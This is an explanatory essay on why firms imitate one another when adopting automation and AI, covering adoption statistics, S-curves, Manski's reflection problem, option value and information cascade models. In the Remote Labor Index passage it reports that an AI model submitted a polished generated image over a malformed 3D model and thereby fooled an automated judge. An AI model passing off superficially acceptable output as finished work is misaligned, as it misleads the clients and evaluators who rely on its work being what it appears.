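# Herding and Imitation in Corporate Adoption of Automation

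## What counts as adoption, imitation and evidence

Economists, finance researchers and organizational sociologists study why firms adopt labor-replacing technology, from industrial robots to artificial intelligence (AI), at about the same time as their peers. A firm may have its own evidence that the technology is profitable, or it may act because its peers have acted or because its managers want to impress investors. Imitation here means adopting because others have adopted, whatever the motive. Herding is narrower and means that many firms make the same choice because each gives more weight to the others' choices than to its own information. Both can be reasonable, since a firm that knows little can do well by following one that knows more.

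Two hypothetical insurers each cut forty claims-handling jobs in the same spring. The first gave AI software to half of its claims teams for six months, found that they closed as many claims in less time with no more errors, and then cut the jobs. The second ran no trial. Its chief executive read that a competitor had attributed its staff cuts to AI, and announced a similar cut three weeks later. The two cuts would look the same in employment statistics, but only the first insurer learned anything about whether the software can handle claims. A third insurer that took both cuts as proof that the software works would overestimate the evidence.

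Real cases are seldom this clear. In February 2026 Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey runs, announced about 4,000 job cuts, nearly half of its workforce. Fortune (2026) reported that Dorsey attributed the cuts to the company's own AI tools and told shareholders he expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. A week later Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune (2026) that nobody at the top had set a percentage target and that leaders across the company had built the plans from the bottom up. By her account, Block resembles the first insurer. A company that cut staff because Dorsey had said other companies were late would resemble the second, though its press release might be much the same as Block's.

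### Announcing, buying, using and cutting

In press reports, "adoption" can refer to any of four events: a firm announces that it will use a technology, buys it, uses it in its regular work, or cuts jobs because of it. These events need not happen in that order, and a firm can go through one without the others. Here adoption means a firm's first regular use of a technology in its own operations. Depth of use, a separate quantity, is how much of the firm's work the technology does after that.

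Adoption rates based on purchases are much higher than those based on use. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), which uses payment data from a corporate card and bill-payment company, put the share of U.S. businesses paying for AI services at 50.4% in March 2026, compared with a government estimate of 18.9%. Part of the gap probably comes from Ramp's clientele, since firms that pick a young payments company may also be quick to buy software. Many firms that pay for AI also spend very little on it. By July the share had reached 56%, and TechInformed (2026) reported that the median adopter in Ramp's data spent $12 per employee a month, against a median of $7,401 among the top 1%.

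Researchers found the same pattern in earlier business software. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999), Fichman and Kemerer described technologies that many firms acquire but few deploy widely, and called the difference between the acquisition and deployment curves the assimilation gap. They warned that anyone who tracks only purchases may misjudge both how far a technology has spread and its future. Their definition, which Swanson quotes in a review of research on information technology, allows a gap between any two events in the process, so one could also compare announcements with use.

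Estimates of AI use also vary with the wording of the survey question and the weighting of firms. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer whose marketing staff draft emails with a chatbot could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts use at 18% of firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

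Surveys of executives give far higher numbers. Research teams at three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 senior managers the same questions. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69% of businesses across the four countries use AI, and 78% in the United States. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of individuals who use generative AI for work at about 41%. The claim "most of our competitors use AI" can therefore be true or false of the same industry in the same month, depending on how adoption is measured.

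Of the four events, job cuts are the least closely tied to adoption. The executives in the four-country survey reported wide use and, so far, small effects on employment. Companies also cut jobs without using AI. Angelo (2026) describes a survey by the advisory firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, many of which had reduced staff whether or not they had adopted AI. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, found from a survey of executives that companies were reducing headcount in anticipation of what AI might soon do.

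### The S-shaped curve

The share of firms that have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and leveling off once few firms remain that could still adopt. Electric motors in American factories followed this path. They supplied about 4% of manufacturing horsepower in 1898, according to Hall's *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004), and the share climbed steadily until about 1940, then settled near 90%. Economists use "diffusion" for both the spread of a technology across firms and its spread across tasks within them, and the horsepower share combines the two.

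The simplest account of the curve comes from the study of epidemics. Let p be the share of firms that have adopted, and suppose a firm learns of the technology only by meeting an adopter. Then p grows at the rate λp(1 − p), where λ is how fast word spreads between firms. If λ is 0.5 a year, adoption grows by about one percentage point a year when 2% of firms have adopted, 12.5 points when half have, and about one point when 98% have.

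Hall gives a second mechanism that can produce an S-curve without imitation, so the curve alone does not show that firms imitate each other. Suppose that firms ignore each other's choices, that each would gain a different amount from the technology, with most gains near the average, and that the price falls steadily. A firm adopts when the price drops below its own gain. The few firms with unusually large gains adopt first, the many with gains near the average follow, and the few with small gains adopt last, which again produces an S-curve.

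The detailed shape of the adoption curve gives a little more information about how adoption spreads. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2016) works out what different mechanisms imply for the curve when adopters differ in almost any way. If the news reaches all firms at once and they simply act on it late, the curve rises fastest at the start and is not S-shaped. If adoption spreads by contact, it cannot accelerate once half the population has adopted. It can if firms wait until enough others have adopted, or until earlier adopters' results convince them. However, Young plots two curves from different models that look almost the same, and cautions that this kind of analysis does not replace data on individual adopters. The method is harder to apply to AI because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, which created a break in the series whose acceleration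 one would want to measure.

### Five reasons to follow

When firms do respond to one another, they may have any of five motives. A firm may treat a competitor's adoption as information about whether the technology pays. It may fear that a competitor with lower costs will take its customers. It may want customers, regulators and professional bodies to see it as modern and properly run, a status sociologists call legitimacy. Its managers may think a mistake everyone made will hurt their careers less than one they made alone. Finally, it may expect investors to approve. Roger Lee, who runs the tracker Layoffs.fyi, told Michigan Public (2024) that Wall Street was almost rewarding technology companies for cost discipline, and that this might be encouraging more cuts.

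A competitor's announcement can trigger several of these mechanisms at once, but they have different implications for the technology's value. The desire for legitimacy, a safe career or a higher share price could spread a technology throughout an industry even if it saves no labor. Learning and competition could do so only if firms had misjudged the technology.

### Why firms that move together need not be copying

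Technology companies laid off more than 120,000 people in 2022. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why “Copycat” Layoffs Won’t Help Tech Companies*, Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor of organizational behavior, attributes the layoffs to a social contagion in which companies imitate each other almost mindlessly. FOX Business' *Layoffs* reported that the companies mostly cited economic conditions and the fear of a recession. Pfeffer may be right, but both explanations are consistent with the layoffs happening around the same time.

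Firms can adopt the same technology at about the same time without imitating one another if they respond to the same event. When rain starts, people along a street open their umbrellas within seconds of each other without copying anyone. *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy* (2024) calls such behavior "proximately atomistic but ultimately social" because each person acts alone, but on a shared habit. Similarly, a minimum wage increase affects every restaurant chain in a state on the same day, and a vendor may offer the same discount to every bank on its list. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) records a 41% fall in the effective price of AI models after OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens (the units of text that the models process) in March 2026 to $0.68. Firms for which AI had been slightly too expensive could all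 have adopted it independently in the following weeks.

There is some direct evidence that layoffs at different firms have shared causes. *Competitors' Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that when a large American firm announces layoffs, its competitors' share prices tend to move in the same direction as its own, and concludes that the announcements mostly contain industry-wide news. But share prices reflect what investors inferred, and managers in the same industry could still have copied each other's layoffs.

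The economist Charles Manski called the general form of this difficulty the reflection problem. A group's average behavior is made up of its members' behavior, so a researcher who finds that members resemble the average cannot conclude from this alone that the average influenced them. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the researcher to someone who knows nothing of optics and watches a person and a mirror image move together. However long the observer watched, they could not tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something outside moves both.

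A small example shows how complete the problem can be. Suppose that a firm's probability of adopting, in percentage points, equals βm + γw. Here m is the percentage of firms in its industry that have adopted, and w is the percentage by which the industry's wages have risen. The number γ measures the response to wages. The number β is the reaction slope: how many points a firm's own adoption rises when the share of adopting competitors rises by one point. Averaged over the whole industry, the equation becomes m = βm + γw, and therefore

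m = γw / (1 − β).

Suppose wages rise by 10% in trucking and 20% in warehousing, and 20% of trucking firms and 40% of warehousing firms adopt. With no imitation (β = 0), γ = 2 fits both industries exactly, but so do β = 0.5 with γ = 1 and β = 0.9 with γ = 0.2. A researcher who surveyed every firm in both industries still could not tell which pair is right. Checking whether firms in high-adoption industries are more likely to adopt doesn't help, because a firm drawn at random from an industry where 40% have adopted has a 40% chance of being an adopter, whatever the value of β. That value matters in practice, because a subsidy that directly raised each firm's probability of adopting by one point would raise adoption by one point if β were 0, by two if it were 0.5, and by ten if it were 0.9.

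The problem eases if wages also differ between firms in the same industry. A researcher can then estimate γ from each firm's response to its own wages and test whether industry averages explain anything more. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski 1991) shows that this requires the characteristics that define a group to be moderately related to those that drive behavior directly. The researcher must also know in advance whom each member watches, because they cannot infer it from data on behavior. A bank's managers may watch banks of the same size, banks in the same city, or whichever companies the business press is writing about.

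### Evidence that can separate the causes

Randomizing information is the most direct way around the reflection problem. A researcher tells a randomly chosen half of a sample of firms how many of their competitors have adopted, then compares the two halves' plans. Because chance decided who received the news, neither a shared wage rise nor the firm's own conduct can explain a difference between the halves. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) did this with about 3,000 Italian firms in *The Innovation Race*. The method shows whether firms respond to one another, but not easily why, because news that competitors have adopted is both a threat and a hint that the technology works.

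Timing is easier to observe but harder to interpret. SMU's *Layoff Announcements Come in Clusters* (2017) describes research by Julian Kolev and a co-author on Fortune 500 companies, in which one large firm's layoff announcement sets off others in its industry within days. Kolev calls this cause and effect, with a leader and followers. But the same research finds that firms like to announce layoffs just after bad economic news, and a few days is very little time to decide on a mass layoff. Some followers had probably already decided on their cuts and were waiting for a day when the news would attract less notice, so the leader's announcement affected when they announced the cuts but not the decision to make them.

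A firm's earlier performance can help show whether AI or imitation explains its job cuts. Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026) reported that Block's shares rose as much as 25% on the news of its cuts, after falling more than 16% over the previous year and 76% over five years. Axios judged that the decline had put Dorsey under pressure, but he denied that the layoffs had to do with financial performance. A company in that position might have cut staff even without AI or an example to follow. The useful comparison is between firms with similar past performance, only some of which had just seen a competitor cut staff.

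Executives' stated reasons for adopting automation are also evidence, and Manski lists such statements alongside experiments and observed behavior. But a chief executive who copied a competitor has a strong incentive to cite a trial of the technology instead.

The remaining evidence is results after adoption. If firms cut jobs because they had good evidence, their own or borrowed, the cuts should pay off on average. In the Gartner survey, 80% of companies reported workforce reductions, which were not correlated with higher returns. John Graham, who works on a survey of chief financial officers, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives perceive are for now "more of a wish than a realized fact". Poor early results do not prove copying, because sound investments in new technology can take years to pay off, as computers did. A firm's decision to keep a technology does not prove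 that it pays off either. Hall points out that firms rarely abandon equipment, since they cannot recover what they spent on installing it and learning to use it. Job cuts are more revealing, because a firm that cut staff after a competitor's announcement and then finds the work undone has to hire again, and outsiders can count the new hires.

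## How a firm would decide on evidence alone

Judging whether firms copy each other too readily requires knowing what they would do if they looked only at costs and returns. Economists usually start from the threshold model, in which a firm adopts a technology once the payoff passes a level that differs from firm to firm. Hall's S-curve, which does not rely on imitation, comes from this model.

Firm size is the simplest source of the differences. Suppose that claims software costs C dollars to install however many people an insurer employs, and saves s dollars a year per claims handler for five years. At a 10% discount rate, which values a dollar received next year at about 91 cents today, five yearly savings of one dollar are worth $3.79 now. The software therefore pays for any insurer with more than n* claims handlers, where

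n* = C / (3.79 s).

If C is $10 million and s is $4,000, n* is about 660. If the price halves, n* falls to 330, and a group of middle-sized insurers adopts at about the same time, though none of them has looked at what the others are doing. Rising wages have the same effect, since they raise s.

### Corn seed and diesel locomotives

The best-known test of whether profit drives adoption comes from farming. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied how hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing selected lines of corn, spread across the United States. For each state and crop district, he fitted a logistic curve, the curve that the epidemic equation λp(1 − p) produces. He thus summarized adoption in each area with three numbers: when it started, how fast it rose and where it leveled off. He then tested whether profit could explain them.

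*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a later account for a general audience, dates the start of adoption in an area from the year it planted 10% of its corn acreage with hybrids. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. For much of that delay, southern farmers had no good hybrids to buy, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality and good southern ones began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where they expected to sell the most.

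Adoption was also faster where hybrids were more profitable. An area with a λ of 1 took four years to go from 12% to 88% of its final level of adoption, and an area with a λ of 0.5 took eight. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, which meant 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yielded 50, but only three or four on land that yielded 20. Yield per acre and corn acreage per farm together explained a large part of the variation in speed between areas. Griliches reasoned that a larger gain gives farmers more incentive to switch and takes them less time to notice.

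The final adoption levels fit the threshold model best. Most of the Corn Belt reached nearly 100%, but the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas stopped at 30 to 60% because hybrid seed was profitable there only on the better or irrigated land.

All of this concerns differences between areas. Profit could explain why Iowa overtook Alabama even if every Iowa farmer was copying his neighbor. Griliches accepted that social factors might decide which individual adopts first or last, but thought that they mostly cancel out over larger areas. He also admitted that the effects of poor corn land and of farmers' poverty are hard to separate, though he pointed out that acceptance was slow on the western fringe of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not poor. He went too far in predicting that wherever farmers seemed to ignore a profitable change, a closer look would show that it was less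 profitable than it seemed, because a theory that treats every exception this way is hard to refute.

Data on individual Iowa farmers show that almost none planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time. They dealt with their doubts by testing it on a small part of their land, and only those who first tried it late in the process started with a larger share. These late starters had probably seen enough of other people's harvests to skip some of the testing.

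In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly firms in four industries came to use twelve innovations, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. In his model, the share of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in a given period depends on how many firms already use it, how profitable it is and how much it costs to install. Metcalfe reports in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that half of the firms in an industry had adopted an innovation after five to ten years on average, and that profitability and cost explained about nine tenths of the differences in speed. Firms were also slow to extend their use of an innovation after first adopting it. Of 30 randomly chosen railroads, more than 70% took over eight years to switch fully to diesel.

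Mansfield called the speed of this process the "rate of imitation", but his equation would fit just as well if firms were only responding to a machine that kept getting better and cheaper. Metcalfe makes the related criticism that price and profitability change during diffusion, partly because of diffusion itself, as suppliers expand and learn from their customers. The old technology may also improve, as sailing ships did when they faced competition from steam, so the payoff a firm should be estimating keeps changing.

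The corn and locomotive studies have a more basic limit as evidence about herding, because Griliches and Mansfield studied technologies that worked. Their results show that among good technologies, the more profitable ones spread faster. Learning whether firms also rush into bad ones would require a sample that includes failures.

### The value of waiting

The threshold model above assumes that an insurer knows how much the software will save. Suppose instead that an insurer with 1,000 claims handlers can pay $10 million for a system that saves $4 million a year for five years if it works, and nothing if it fails. The five years of savings are worth $15.2 million today, so the insurer gains $5.2 million if the system works and loses $10 million if it doesn't. If the probability of success is p, the expected value of the purchase in millions of dollars is 15.2p − 10, which is positive when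 p exceeds 66%. At 70% the expected value is $0.6 million, and a manager who considered only this figure would buy.

Now suppose that in a year the insurer will know whether the system works. If it waits, it buys only in the good case, so it has a 70% chance of gaining $5.2 million a year from now and no chance of losing $10 million. Today that is worth

0.7 × 5.16 / 1.1 = $3.3 million,

more than five times the value of buying at once. Economists call the extra $2.7 million the option value of waiting. It consists of a 30% chance of avoiding a $10 million loss, worth $3 million, minus about $0.3 million because the gains arrive a year late.

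Under these assumptions, the insurer should buy immediately only if it is about 96% sure that the system works. This threshold depends heavily on the cost of delay. If the system will be obsolete five years from now no matter when the insurer buys it, waiting a year also loses a year's savings. Waiting is then worth $1.7 million at a 70% chance of success, and the threshold for buying immediately falls to 79%.

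The insurer can also pay to find out whether the system works. If a vendor offers a one-year trial that costs $1 million, saves nothing and settles the question, trying first is worth $2.3 million, still far more than buying outright. The Iowa farmers who started with a small plot did much the same thing.

A firm deciding on evidence runs a trial where it can and is prepared to drop the purchase if the result is bad. An insurer that skips the trial and buys the whole system at 70% needs some further reason, such as the disadvantage of lagging its rivals or a wish to please its investors. A firm that stays out while others adopt is not necessarily slow or badly informed, because waiting can be the better choice even when the purchase would be profitable on average.

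### What firms know about AI's returns

For a firm considering AI, the hard part is estimating p, and the experience of other firms has so far helped little. The broadest evidence is the four-country survey of senior managers in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). More than 90% of the managers saw no effect of AI on employment at their own firm over the previous three years, and 89% saw none on labor productivity, measured as sales per employee. A small percentage reported productivity gains.

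These answers do not prove that AI fails to benefit firms. The executives, who answered between November 2025 and January 2026, used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a firm that uses a tool lightly should expect a small effect. Executives also cannot see what sales would have been without AI, so modest gains are easy to miss. The survey also found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. A vendor could present this as a benefit of AI, but if nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity, most of the difference probably existed before the firms adopted it.

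The same executives expected AI to have much larger effects over the next three years. On average they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. About half of the expected productivity gain would come from having fewer workers. American executives predicted a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. American employees, asked the same questions, expected AI to add jobs.

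Firms that invest heavily in AI are relying mostly on forecasts, because few have seen returns. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are well placed to make these forecasts for their own firms. That is reasonable, but executives also read the same news, and coverage of AI and the economy has grown enormously since 2022. If an executive's estimate of p comes from the press, a decision that looks independent may already be influenced by what other firms have said.

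*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller firms expected modest gains in employment. It found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment, but a shift from routine clerical jobs toward skilled technical ones. The threshold model would predict the difference between large and small firms, because a large firm can spread the fixed cost of a system over more clerical workers. However, large firms also tend to have more outside shareholders to impress, so the pattern fits other motives as well.

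### How quickly the evidence ages

A trial of AI can be out of date within months, whereas an Iowa farmer could learn something useful about the next season from a trial of hybrid corn, even though the corn also improved over the years. The clearest measurements come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents, systems that carry out a whole task on their own. The test uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was about $633. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compared its work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

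By July 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* listed Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 15.8%. Anthropic announced the model's successor on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the results table in its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at 41.3%.

As a rough calculation, suppose a firm gives each project to an agent first, at a cost of $150, and hires a freelancer for $633 if the agent fails. Trying the agent saves money if it succeeds more than 150/633, or 24%, of the time. At a 15.8% success rate, the firm would spend about $683 per project, $50 more than by hiring a freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it would spend about $521 and save $111. A firm using this calculation would have rejected AI in July and adopted it in November. The $150 is the most that the testers allowed Fable 5 to spend on a project, so the true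 cost may be lower. For a typical $200 project, though, an agent that cost $150 would have to succeed 75% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That was not true in the first test, where the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of their total value. Newer models no longer seem to have this problem. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects take humans longer.

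Part of the improvement came from how the testers ran the models. By the time of Fable 5, they had raised the budget from $30 a project to between $50 and $150, and had added professional software and a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it improved. A firm that tries a good model with a poor setup can therefore reject a system that would have worked.

It can also make the opposite mistake if it lets AI check the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, where its average matched that of human evaluators. But the judge accepted 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator. The 3D model behind it was malformed, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the 3D file.

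An insurer can't get its own p from any of these scores. The index leaves out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, and claims handling usually involves one or both. But the speed of change affects the insurer's decision in two opposite ways.

Rapid progress is a reason to wait, because next year's system will probably be better and may cost less. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. If the price of the insurer's system also fell by 20% over the year, from $10 million to $8 million, waiting would be worth $4.6 million instead of $3.3 million.

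The rapid improvement of AI models is also a reason to move early, because a poor test result goes out of date as quickly as a good one. An insurer that tested an agent in October 2025, found it useless and put off the next review for two years would be relying on an outdated result. If a better system is always on the way, a firm that keeps waiting for it never adopts one and gives up the savings. The insurer can avoid much of this problem with a small, early trial. It keeps a set of past claims with known correct outcomes, runs each new model on them, and buys when the results pass its threshold. Most of the work goes into building the test, which can be reused when the model changes.

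An insurer that runs no trials learns from waiting only if another insurer adopts and that insurer's results become visible. If every insurer waits for another to go first, p is still 70% after a year.

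## Learning from what other firms do

Suppose one insurer does go first. Its competitors see the purchase long before they see whether it paid off, and often they never see the result. They can still learn something, because the buyer presumably had a reason to buy. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) show that when everyone reasons this way, rational people can all make the wrong choice, even when they collectively have enough information to avoid it.

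Banerjee's example has 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Restaurant A is initially slightly more likely to be the better one, but 99 of the 100 have private information that favors B. The one person whose information favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so she relies on A's slight initial advantage and goes there too. The third person knows that the second would have chosen A whatever her information, so he learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same is true of everyone after him, and all 100 end up at A.

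### Why the third insurer ignores its own evidence

The same reasoning applies to a hundred insurers that decide one after another whether to buy the same claims system. Before any assessment, the system is as likely to work as to fail. A buyer would gain as much from a working system as it would lose on a failed one, so an insurer buys if it puts the chance of success above 50%. Each insurer has made its own quick assessment, which economists call a private signal and which is right 60% of the time. Each insurer sees the earlier insurers' choices but not their signals, and flips a coin if it puts the chance of success at exactly 50%.

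The first insurer has only its own signal. The chance of a good signal is 60% if the system works and 40% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a good signal therefore multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a probability of 60%, so the insurer buys. A bad signal would divide the odds by 1.5, and the insurer would decline, so its choice reveals its signal.

If the first insurer bought and the second also has a good signal, the second buys. If the second has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out and it flips a coin. The probabilities for the first two choices are:

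| First two choices | If the system works | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy | 48% | 28% |
| Both decline | 28% | 48% |
| One buys, one declines | 24% | 24% |

Suppose the third insurer has seen two purchases and has a bad signal. The purchases alone put the odds of success at 48:28, or 63%. The bad signal divides these odds by 1.5, which lowers the probability to 53%, so the insurer buys despite its bad signal. It would also have bought with a good signal, so the fourth insurer learns nothing from its purchase and is in the same position, as is every insurer after it. This is an information cascade, in which it is rational to ignore one's own information and follow earlier choices.

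If the first two insurers choose differently, their signals cancel out and the third is in the position of the first. Each pair of insurers thus either starts a cascade or returns the group to the beginning. If the system works, a pair is 48% likely to start a cascade of purchases and 28% likely to start a cascade of refusals. The group therefore ends up wrong with probability

28 / (48 + 28) = 37%.

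If the system doesn't work, the calculation is the same with adoption and rejection swapped. When signals are right with probability q, the chance of a correct cascade is q(1 + q) / [2(1 − q + q²)].

An insurer that ignored all the others would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching them reduces its risk of error by only three percentage points. If the hundred insurers shared their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time, assuming the signals are independent. Sharing would help much less if every insurer had formed its view at the same vendor's presentation.

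More accurate signals make cascades more reliable, but much information still goes unused. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculated that watching others' choices always brings less than half the improvement that seeing everyone's signals would.

### What starts, breaks and reverses a cascade

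Cascades start easily. When signals are right 60% of the time, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten insurers have decided is below 0.1%. The order of the signals matters more than their overall balance. Everyone buys if the first two signals are good and the next two bad, but nobody buys if the two bad signals come first.

A well-informed leader can start a cascade alone. If the first insurer's signal is slightly more accurate than the others', and the others know it, the second insurer defers to it and so do all the rest. The group then relies on one signal, and the chance of a correct outcome falls from 63% to just over 60%. A public report that is only slightly more reliable than an insurer's own assessment has the same effect if it comes out before anyone has decided. The 2021 review notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order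 of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

Cascades are also easy to break, because a thousand purchases can contain no more information than the first two. Suppose a thousand insurers have bought a system and an independent test of it, also right 60% of the time, then comes out negative. The probability that the system is a success falls from 63% to 53%. The next insurer with a bad signal of its own puts the probability at 43% and declines to buy. Even a negative public test that is right only 54% of the time would be enough to make insurers use their own signals again. Conformity that rests on penalties for standing out, by contrast, becomes harder to break as more people conform.

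Groups are more likely to end up right when public information keeps arriving. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much more likely for signals that are right 75% of the time. Without public information, 81% of groups were in a correct cascade by the thousandth decision. The share rose to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand decisions, and to 98% with an average of ten.

The possibility that circumstances have changed can also end a cascade. The 2021 review gives an example in which, after a hundred decisions, there is a 5% chance that the better choice has changed. The next person relies on their own signal again, a new cascade forms, and the chance that the group switches is a little over 9%, nearly twice the chance that the better choice has changed. A new AI model is a much stronger reason to reconsider, so a cascade of firms that rejected AI in 2025 should not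 have lasted long.

The 1992 paper's example of a reversal is a village in New Mexico where the share of 84 growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but by 1949 only 3% still planted it because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. The paper presents this as a possible incorrect cascade. But the threefold yield was a good reason to try the seed without copying anyone, and the growers dropped it after eating the corn. The model cannot describe their change of mind because each person in it decides once and nobody learns from experience.

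### How well the model fits firms

There is some evidence of cascades outside the model. The 2021 review cites a study in which patients refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them, and another in which downloads of free software fell steeply with each step down a popularity ranking. In both cases, individuals had little time or reason to investigate. A company considering replacing part of its workforce can usually find out more, and the main objections to applying the model to firms are based on this difference.

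The model assumes that firms see each other's choices but not the results. If everyone instead learned at once whether a purchased system works, a failed system would lose money for its first buyer and nobody would follow. The first purchase of a working system would persuade everyone else, so the group would go wrong only if the first two insurers both declined, which happens with 28% of working systems. Averaged over working and failed systems, the chance of a lasting mistake would fall from 37% to 14%. The remaining mistakes would all be working systems that nobody buys, because nobody learns that a system works until someone uses it.

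Results are seldom so clear in practice. Nine in ten managers surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity, and competitors can hardly learn from a result that the firm itself can't see. Cascades of purchases are therefore more plausible for AI used in office work than for machines whose output is easy to count.

A stronger objection is that firms can run trials. In a cascade the earlier choices justify only 63% confidence, however many firms have made them, so a bad result from any trial that is right more than 63% of the time should outweigh them all. The model leaves this out by giving each firm one signal of fixed quality. Among real firms, a cascade can persist only if trials are expensive or slow, or if firms trust other firms' choices more than they should. A cheap trial should therefore appeal to firms that follow others to learn from them, but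 much less to firms that do so to please investors or protect their managers' reputations.

Firms can also adopt a technology to different extents. An insurer with doubts can install the system in just one team. If other firms can see how widely each adopter uses the system, they can infer its doubts, and the 2021 review explains that cascades generally don't form when actions vary continuously with beliefs. But if a press release reports the adoption and not its extent, other firms again see only a yes-or-no choice.

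The Iowa farmers show how hard it is to identify a cascade in data. They took nine years on average to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and most often said they adopted it because a neighbor had. The 1992 paper suggests that they were in a cascade of refusals until better information arrived. But farmers who were waiting for improved seed, or testing hybrid corn on a few acres, would also have taken years and watched their neighbors' fields. The farmers could also see their neighbors' harvests, so they could learn from results as well as choices.

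The last objection concerns how people use information. In laboratory tests of cascades, subjects draw balls from an urn and guess its contents after seeing earlier subjects' guesses. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), which reports a new experiment of this kind, describes a 2010 meta-study by Georg Weizsäcker in which subjects followed their own signal more often than was optimal for them. This hurts the individual but helps everyone who comes later. If every undecided insurer in the example above followed its own signal instead of flipping a coin, the group would be wrong 31% of the time instead of 37%.

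Company managers may not share this tendency. In a field experiment described in the 2021 review, professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals. Laboratory subjects also know exactly how reliable each signal is, while an insurer has to guess how much its competitors knew.

*Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that cascades are less of a problem when people observe fewer of one another, because early choices then carry less weight. An extra connection helps the firm that gains it but can make that firm's choice less informative to others. Industry newsletters that report every adoption could have both effects.

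However, imitation does not always make a herd less informative. In the model of *Informative Imitation* (2026), some firms know more than others and each firm sees only a few recent choices. When uninformed firms copy those choices, runs of adoption last longer, so a newcomer who sees a run is more likely to be seeing part of a long one. A long run is better evidence because more of the informed firms have had the chance to end it.

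### Copying the common, the prominent or the successful

In the cascade model, every earlier choice counts as evidence, but real firms are more selective about whom they copy. Haunschild and Miner (1997) distinguished three patterns in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*. In frequency imitation, a firm copies what many others do. In trait imitation, it copies firms with certain features, such as size or success. In outcome imitation, it copies a practice that seems to have worked for others.

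They tested the distinction on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993, examining which investment bank each buyer hired as its adviser. They measured outcomes by the premium, the amount paid for the target company above its market value, and counted a low premium as a success. All three patterns occurred independently of one another, but buyers learned from outcomes only when the outcomes were very conspicuous. According to *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997), firms sometimes still chose banks associated with high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful. When the value of the target or the skill of the bank was hard to judge, firms gave more weight to how many others used a bank and less to premiums.

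Choosing an adviser differs from replacing workers and is easier to reverse. But if firms learned from acquisition premiums, which are measurable, only when the results were conspicuous, they probably learn even less from competitors' results with AI, where gains are hard to see. They would then rely more on how many competitors have adopted AI and which ones. Neither pattern shows why firms imitate, since a firm that copies the largest company in its industry may think that company is well informed or may want to look like it.

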